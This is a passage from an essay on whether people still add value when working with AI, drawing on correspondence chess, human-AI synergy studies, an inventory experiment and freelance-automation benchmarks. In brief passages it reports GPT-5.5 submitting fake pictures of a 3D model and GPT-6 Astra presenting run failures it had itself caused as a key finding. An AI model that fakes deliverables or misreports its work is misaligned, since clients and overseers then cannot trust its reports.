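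Members of a computer-chess forum disagreed about this while the 33rd final was still going. Uski (2023), in *ICCF World Championship 33 Final*, joked that the draws were no wonder with 17 versions of Stockfish playing. Another member, Uri Blass, doubted that every move was Stockfish's. He thought players checked their moves with it but could draw a game in many ways, including with moves that Stockfish doesn't suggest but doesn't rate as mistakes. If he is right, people still make choices, though many of those choices don't affect the result.

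Games would be more informative if they started from unbalanced positions, with one side trying to win and the other defending. Organizers of engine tournaments already do this, and in 2025 the federation agreed to an unrated trial. A better test of this question would be to enter a few unattended engines with the same hardware as everyone else. Edwards calls it a fantasy that someone running Stockfish on a laptop could draw with the top players, and challenges people who claim otherwise to prove it. The challenge is fair, but Edwards himself uses two powerful servers that together examine nearly 100 million positions a second, so the more useful comparison is with what those servers would score without him.

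### What the players say they add

Edwards's best evidence is his 2017 game against Evgeny Lobanov, then the Russian correspondence champion. Edwards prepared a new twelfth move before the game began. It lets Black trap a knight, so engines rejected it, and by his account kept doing so for days. But four moves later, White can sacrifice a bishop and win. Edwards had written a book about that sacrifice and suspected it would work. When he moved the analysis forward to the sacrifice, the engine confirmed that White was winning.

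Engines can't search every line fully, and Edwards suspects that they neglect lines that look lost early on. A person who recognizes a pattern can have the engine search such a line further. This is the clearest example of a human-tool team finding something that the tool would probably have missed, and it happened in the opening, where people now do much of their work. Before a tournament, players study their opponents' past games, discard openings that engines have shown to be inferior and look for positions where a long struggle is possible. Once a game enters a forcing line, the person may have little left to do. Edwards says that he let the computer find the draw in three of his games with Black in the final, so in those games he was closer to supervising an agent than to using a tool.

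He also claims that people are better than engines at planning over dozens of moves when the pawns are locked in place. He called computers "miserable planners" in an interview (Carter, 2023, *GM Jon Edwards 32nd World Correspondence Chess Champion*). His example is a 119-move game against Sergey Osipov in the final. Edwards wanted to force one of Black's pawns forward, which would eventually open the way for an attack. His engines gave the same evaluation to more than a dozen moves at a time, so they couldn't help him choose. He maneuvered for about 40 moves and got the pawn to advance. Forcing it further would have taken more than 50 moves without a capture or pawn move, and the rules allow a draw after 50. He tried something else, but the game was still drawn.

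That game is weaker evidence than the one against Lobanov. Edwards may well have had a plan that no engine would have found, but the engines that rated the moves as equal were not clearly wrong, since the plan did not change the result. Both examples also come from a player's own account of his best work, which does not record the human ideas that made things worse.

Edwards is less confident about the future. In another 2023 paper, *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess*, he writes that engines based on neural networks have changed everything since games like the one against Lobanov. He thinks long maneuvers in fixed positions may now be the main hope left for people. He also blames the Russian team's poor result in the Correspondence Chess Olympiad mainly on sanctions that cut its players off from powerful computers. If he is right, hardware now makes a visible difference at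 the top level, while no one has shown that the human player does.

The human's contribution also takes a lot of time. Edwards ran his engines for five days or more on every move during one long stretch of the Osipov game, and he advises anyone with ambitions at this level to retire first. A hobbyist may enjoy spending thousands of hours for a small chance of one extra win, but a business would need a much larger benefit to justify paying for those hours instead of leaving the engine to work alone.

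### How far chess transfers

Human-engine teams stayed ahead of engines for roughly a decade or two, depending on the starting point and the measure. Deep Blue's victory came 20 years before the Ultimate Challenge, but there was little direct evidence that teams were better than engines until the freestyle events began in 2005, 12 years before the Challenge. Measured by average error, engines with plenty of time were already about level with the teams by 2008.

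Edwards sees correspondence chess as an early warning for other fields, and in 2023 he expected accountants, doctors and lawyers to come under stress within a decade. But chess is unusually easy to hand over to a machine. Its rules never change, so developers can test an engine on as many games as they like. Its goal is also clear, whereas a lawyer may spend much of a case finding out what the client wants. Trust matters less in chess too, because a bad move only loses a game. A wrong diagnosis can kill someone, so a hospital has reasons to keep a doctor involved even after a machine becomes more accurate on average. These differences suggest that people could remain useful for longer elsewhere, but this needs testing in experiments on other kinds of work.

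Other features of chess helped the human. Engines took decades to go from helpful to dominant, and AI may make that transition much faster in other fields. Edwards could test a hunch on an engine before playing a move, while many professionals have no such check. Correspondence chess also gave him days to think, so he wasn't hurt by human slowness, the main disadvantage of people in Gwern's argument.

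## Experiments and paid work: does the human still add anything?

People who use AI at work often do better than people who don't. Researchers call this *augmentation*, and it leaves open whether the AI would have done better without the person. Answering that question requires a test for *synergy*, which means that the person and the AI together beat whichever is better alone. Chess players could run this test because an engine can play by itself, but many studies of AI at work leave out the AI-only case. In a Swedish trial of about 106,000 women, which Gommers and colleagues reported in The Lancet in January 2026, radiologists using AI detected 80.5 percent of breast cancers at screening, against 73.8 percent for pairs of radiologists without it. That is a good result for patients, but no scans went to the AI alone, so the trial can't show whether the radiologists improved on what the AI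 would have done by itself.

### Experiments up to 2023

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, gathered experiments that did test the person alone, the AI alone and the two together. They found 106, published between January 2020 and June 2023, with 370 results among them. To combine tests as different as classifying birds and diagnosing patients, they converted each result to a standard measure called Hedges' g:

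g = (average score of one group − average score of the other) / standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how much individual scores vary, and the full formula also corrects for small samples. On a test with a standard deviation of 10 points, a g of 0.5 is a difference of 5 points.

| Comparison | Average g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Team against the person alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
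| Team against the better of person and AI | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The same, for decisions between fixed options | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| The same, for creating content | +0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| The same, where the person alone beat the AI | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| The same, where the AI alone beat the person | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

On that 10-point test, people with AI would score 6.4 points more than people without it, but 2.3 points less than the better of the two alone. The gain on content-creation tasks could be due to chance, although these tasks went significantly better than decision tasks. The most important result for competition is that teams gained when the person was better than the AI and lost when the AI was better.

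One set of experiments in the sample shows this clearly, because the researchers used the same set-up for two tasks and the AI was 73 percent accurate at both. People classifying birds were right 81 percent of the time alone and 90 percent with the AI. People detecting fake hotel reviews were right 55 percent of the time alone and 69 percent with the AI, which was still worse than the AI alone.

Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are worse than the AI at a task are also bad at judging when to overrule it. Each review is either fake or genuine, so overruling the AI either corrects a mistake or introduces one. If participants overruled it on 20 out of 100 reviews and ended up four points below it, they were right 8 times and wrong 12 times. That 40 percent success rate is better than the 27 percent expected from overruling at random, but overruling improves accuracy only if it is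 right more than half the time. With an AI that is 95 percent accurate, random overruling would be right 5 percent of the time, so a person would have to be far better at spotting its mistakes to add anything.

These averages are out of date and cover a fairly narrow set of arrangements. In more than 95 percent of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's advice, so the results are of little use for judging supervised agents. Only three experiments gave the person and the AI separate parts of the job. The comparison is also slightly unfair to teams, because the better of two noisy scores tends to be inflated by luck. But the problem with overruling doesn't depend on the age of the AI, and it gets worse as the AI becomes stronger than people at more tasks.

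Creative work may be moving that way too. *Multi-agent AI systems outperform human teams in creativity* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared ideas from human teams and teams of AI agents on six problems, such as plastic waste and employee attrition. Human judges who didn't know the source found the AI ideas much more novel and about equally useful. On a combined scale, the AI teams averaged 0.297 and the human teams 0.151. The study didn't test humans working with AI, who might have done better than either group.

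Firms may be slow to act on results like these. In MIT Sloan's *When humans and AI work best together*, Vaccaro says that organizations tend to overestimate how well their existing systems work. A firm that never tries the AI alone could go years without learning that it outperforms the firm's workers using AI tools, at least until a competitor tries it.

### An inventory game that people improved

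A more recent experiment did find synergy, and in a task where the AI was already strong. Baek, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents for Inventory Control*, had 69 participants in a classroom play a game in which they repeatedly ordered stock of a product, with demand taken from a clothing retailer's sales data. Ordering too little loses sales, and ordering too much costs money for storage. The score was

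(p × units sold − h × units left over) / (p × units demanded)

with each quantity added up over the whole game, and with losses counted as zero. Here p is the profit on a unit and h is the cost of storing one for a period. Scoring 1 would mean serving every customer without ever having anything left over, which nobody can expect to do when demand is uncertain.

Each participant was to play three products, one under each of three arrangements, in random order. Baek and colleagues also ran the same products with no person involved. The AI was a language model that could see a standard ordering formula's recommendation and override it.

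| Who decides | Average score |
|---|---|
| The formula alone | 0.376 |
| A person advised by the formula | 0.466 |
| The AI alone | 0.482 |
| A person advised by the formula and the AI | 0.534 |
| The AI, with a person's guidance every four periods | 0.464 |

People raised the AI's score by about 11 percent. The earlier experiments suggested they would lower it, since the AI alone did slightly better than people with the old formula. Baek and colleagues found that people stepped in when the AI had misjudged the situation, for example when it failed to detect that an order had gone missing. The game also shows players demand and deliveries as they play, which probably helps them learn when to distrust the advice, although this feedback may come late because orders can take several periods to arrive. By contrast, someone sorting hotel reviews may never find out which answers were wrong.

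An average like this can mislead. Suppose the AI scores 0.5, and half the players would score 0.4 alone and the other half 0.6. If the weak players copy the AI and the strong ones ignore it, the teams average 0.55. That beats both the AI and the average person working alone, but no player has scored higher than the better of their own solo score and the AI's. An employer could do at least as well by hiring only the strong players and giving them no AI. Baek and colleagues compared the spread of scores with and without the AI's help, and calculated that at least 30 to 60 percent of people, depending on the product, must have done better with the AI than either they or the AI would have done alone.

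People who supervised an agent with only occasional guidance did significantly worse than people who made each decision, and they didn't improve on the AI alone. (The small drop from 0.482 to 0.464 may be chance.) It seems that because they no longer controlled individual orders, they couldn't catch the AI's mistakes in time. But they supervised on a fixed timetable, and a supervisor who has to approve any unusual order might do better.

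*Searching for Synergy in Shared Workspace Human-AI Collaboration* (Kotalwar, Das and Rosé, 2026) offers some support for that, but it has a large limitation because its people were simulated. The researchers gave an agent 38 data-analysis tasks from archaeology, then added one or two simulated collaborators running on the same language model. The agent scored 0.71 alone, a little less with one collaborator and 0.63 with two. When the team first agreed on who knew what and whose approval each kind of action needed, the score with two collaborators rose to about 0.76. These collaborators brought little knowledge that the agent lacked, so the experiment mostly measures how much coordination lowers performance. Real experts would bring more knowledge, but they would also take longer to answer.

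The inventory game was voluntary and did not affect grades. Baek and colleagues tested their AI methods with Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5 Mini, which are lighter models and now outdated. They acknowledge that stronger models, or a better way to give guidance, could narrow or reverse the gap between deciding and guiding.

Their scores also leave out the cost of the person. Suppose the AI alone would earn $500 on a product in a season, and a person's help adds 11 percent, or about $54. If ordering takes two minutes a week for 20 weeks, at $30 an hour, the person costs $20 and is worth paying for. On a product that earns $100, the person adds only about $11, which is less than the $20 cost. As with the checks on an agent's errors in the discussion of Grace, people are still worth paying where the stakes of each decision are high.

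### Agents on paid work

The Remote Labor Index tests agents on jobs that clients have paid for. According to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*, it consists of 240 freelance projects in 23 fields, including architecture, game development and video animation. The agent has to deliver the finished work without help. Human graders compare it with a paid professional's version, as The Decoder explains. The *automation rate* is the share of projects on which they rate the agent's work at least as good.

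When Ren, Hausenloy and colleagues (2025) introduced the index in October 2025, the best agent's rate was 2.5 percent. By July 2026 the best rate was 15.8 percent, for Claude Fable 5, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. In November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported 41.3 percent for Fable 5.2.

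Better models were only part of the cause. *AI打工大排行* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, reports that the Center for AI Safety also added a second agent for the July tests. This agent did part of a human supervisor's job by inspecting the work as a demanding client would and sending it back for corrections.

This is very fast progress, but the index compares agents with the finished work of professionals who had no access to today's AI, so it doesn't measure how agents compare with professionals who use it. The projects are worth about $144,000 in total, or $600 each on average, and the agent running Fable 5 could spend up to $150 on each. Suppose a client always tries an agent first for $150 and hires a professional for $600 when it fails. If the agent succeeds 15.8 percent of the time, the average project costs $655, which is more than hiring the professional directly. At 41.3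 percent it costs $502, which leaves almost $100 for checking the agent's work. But if AI tools let the professional charge $300 for the same job, trying the agent first costs $326 on average even at the higher success rate, which is again more than the professional alone.

Checking the work is also hard. 新智元 reports that when the Center for AI Safety tried AI graders in place of human ones, the AI graders overstated GPT-5.5's success rate almost threefold. In one project, GPT-5.5 had submitted fake pictures of a 3D model, which a grader could discover only by opening the model. A client also can't simply send agents the short jobs. The evaluation group METR measures agents by how long their tasks would take a person, assuming that longer tasks are harder for AI. According to 新智元, that assumption holds in areas such as programming but did not hold on the index.

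The research group Epoch AI tested agents on its own staff's work, such as graphic design and research planning, and graded them by the standard it applies to employees (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). In October the best models met 65 percent of the requirements, which still counts as failing because a person has to find and fix what is wrong. In a pilot experiment, for example, GPT-6 Astra set the limits on the models it was testing so low that 22 percent of runs returned no answer, then presented these failures as a key finding about the models.

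In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that Fable 5.2 had reached 82 percent, but that none of six models met the employee standard on any task. This is good evidence that people still add something to the work Epoch does. It is weaker evidence about how long they will, because Epoch had already removed a chart-making task that Fable 5.1 could usually do at the first attempt, and now partly automates that step in its daily work. If Epoch keeps dropping tasks once AI can do them, people will tend to look indispensable on the remaining tasks.

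In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) also found that the strongest model still falls well behind people in important parts of many tasks. He adds that these gaps are no longer simple errors, which makes them harder to describe. They are presumably also harder for a supervisor to catch.

Developers nevertheless present agents as a way to save people's time and attention, much as Gwern predicted. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* promotes the model for tedious jobs such as filling in forms and updating customer records. It also advertises the model's speed. On a test of computer use, Astra took about 40 minutes per task, compared with 75 for an earlier model, and scored higher. OpenAI tells users that they can delegate with more confidence because the model understands their intentions better and restrains its own behavior. If a person spends ten minutes checking each task, the check takes up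 12 percent of the total time with the earlier model and 20 percent with Astra. Customers who buy an agent for its speed will therefore be more tempted to skip the check, and the agent's better judgment gives them a reason to do so.

### Two research projects

Grace expected tool AI to do most large, one-off work, such as advanced science. By contrast, Latent Space reports that OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki called GPT-6 Astra the automated AI research intern he had wanted. Two of Anthropic's projects in 2026 also look more like managing junior staff than using a tool.

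In September Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Mathematicians had proved the theorem in the 1990s, and the job was to rewrite the proof so that software could verify every step. According to the company's *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*, dozens of agents working under one researcher did this in 11 days.

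The other project was an attack on HAWK, a candidate US standard for digital signatures meant to resist quantum computers. Experts had studied it for two years. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* described in July how Claude Mythos Preview and one researcher had found an attack that effectively halves HAWK's key strength. The model worked for 60 hours, at a usage cost of about $100,000. HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day.

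Both projects fit the supervised agent better than they fit Grace's picture or Gwern's. One researcher can't have chosen each step for dozens of agents, but the agents didn't pick their own goal and work unwatched either. Nobody has repeated the work without the researchers, so how much they contributed is unknown. Both tasks also suited light supervision. Software can verify a formal proof, so a person mainly has to check that it proves the right theorem. Cryptographers can examine an attack once somebody has found it. Epoch's research tasks had no such check, and the agents did much worse on them.

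Anthropic would have saved little money by leaving the researcher out. Even at $200 an hour for all 60 hours, a researcher would have added $12,000 to the $100,000 that the HAWK attack cost. Time is a bigger problem because, as Amdahl's law suggests, the hours a person spends take up a larger share of a project as the agents get faster. Anthropic reports that its newest models formalized the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours. If a person spent ten hours directing the agents in each case, that would be about 4 percent of the 11-day project and a third of the 30-hour one.
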